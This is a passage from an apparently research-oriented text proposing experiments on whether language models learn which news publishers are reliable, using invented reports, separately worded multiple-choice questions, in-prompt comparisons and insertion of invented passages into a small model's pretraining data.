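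The questions also need different wording from the reports, so that a model can't succeed by completing a memorised sentence. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) is a useful example. For each invented fact, it used five multiple-choice questions that were written separately from the training documents and kept out of the training data. Each event in the proposed test should have only two versions, to avoid the scoring problem that Krestnikov found when there are many possible errors.

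The researchers should also put the same reports in the original model's prompt and ask the same questions. If the model follows the better-rated publisher when the reports are in the prompt but not after training, better instructions won't solve the problem, and the builder should concentrate on the copies in the corpus. If it fails in both cases, it may not have learned which publishers are reliable.

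Training a finished model on new reports still differs from pretraining, because the reports come last and make up half of the new data. Researchers could get closer by mixing the reports into the pretraining data of a small model. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted invented passages this way, in both original and paraphrased form. But a small model may know little about real publishers, so its pretraining data would need to include enough of their ordinary articles, with their names attached, for it to learn how the publishers differ.
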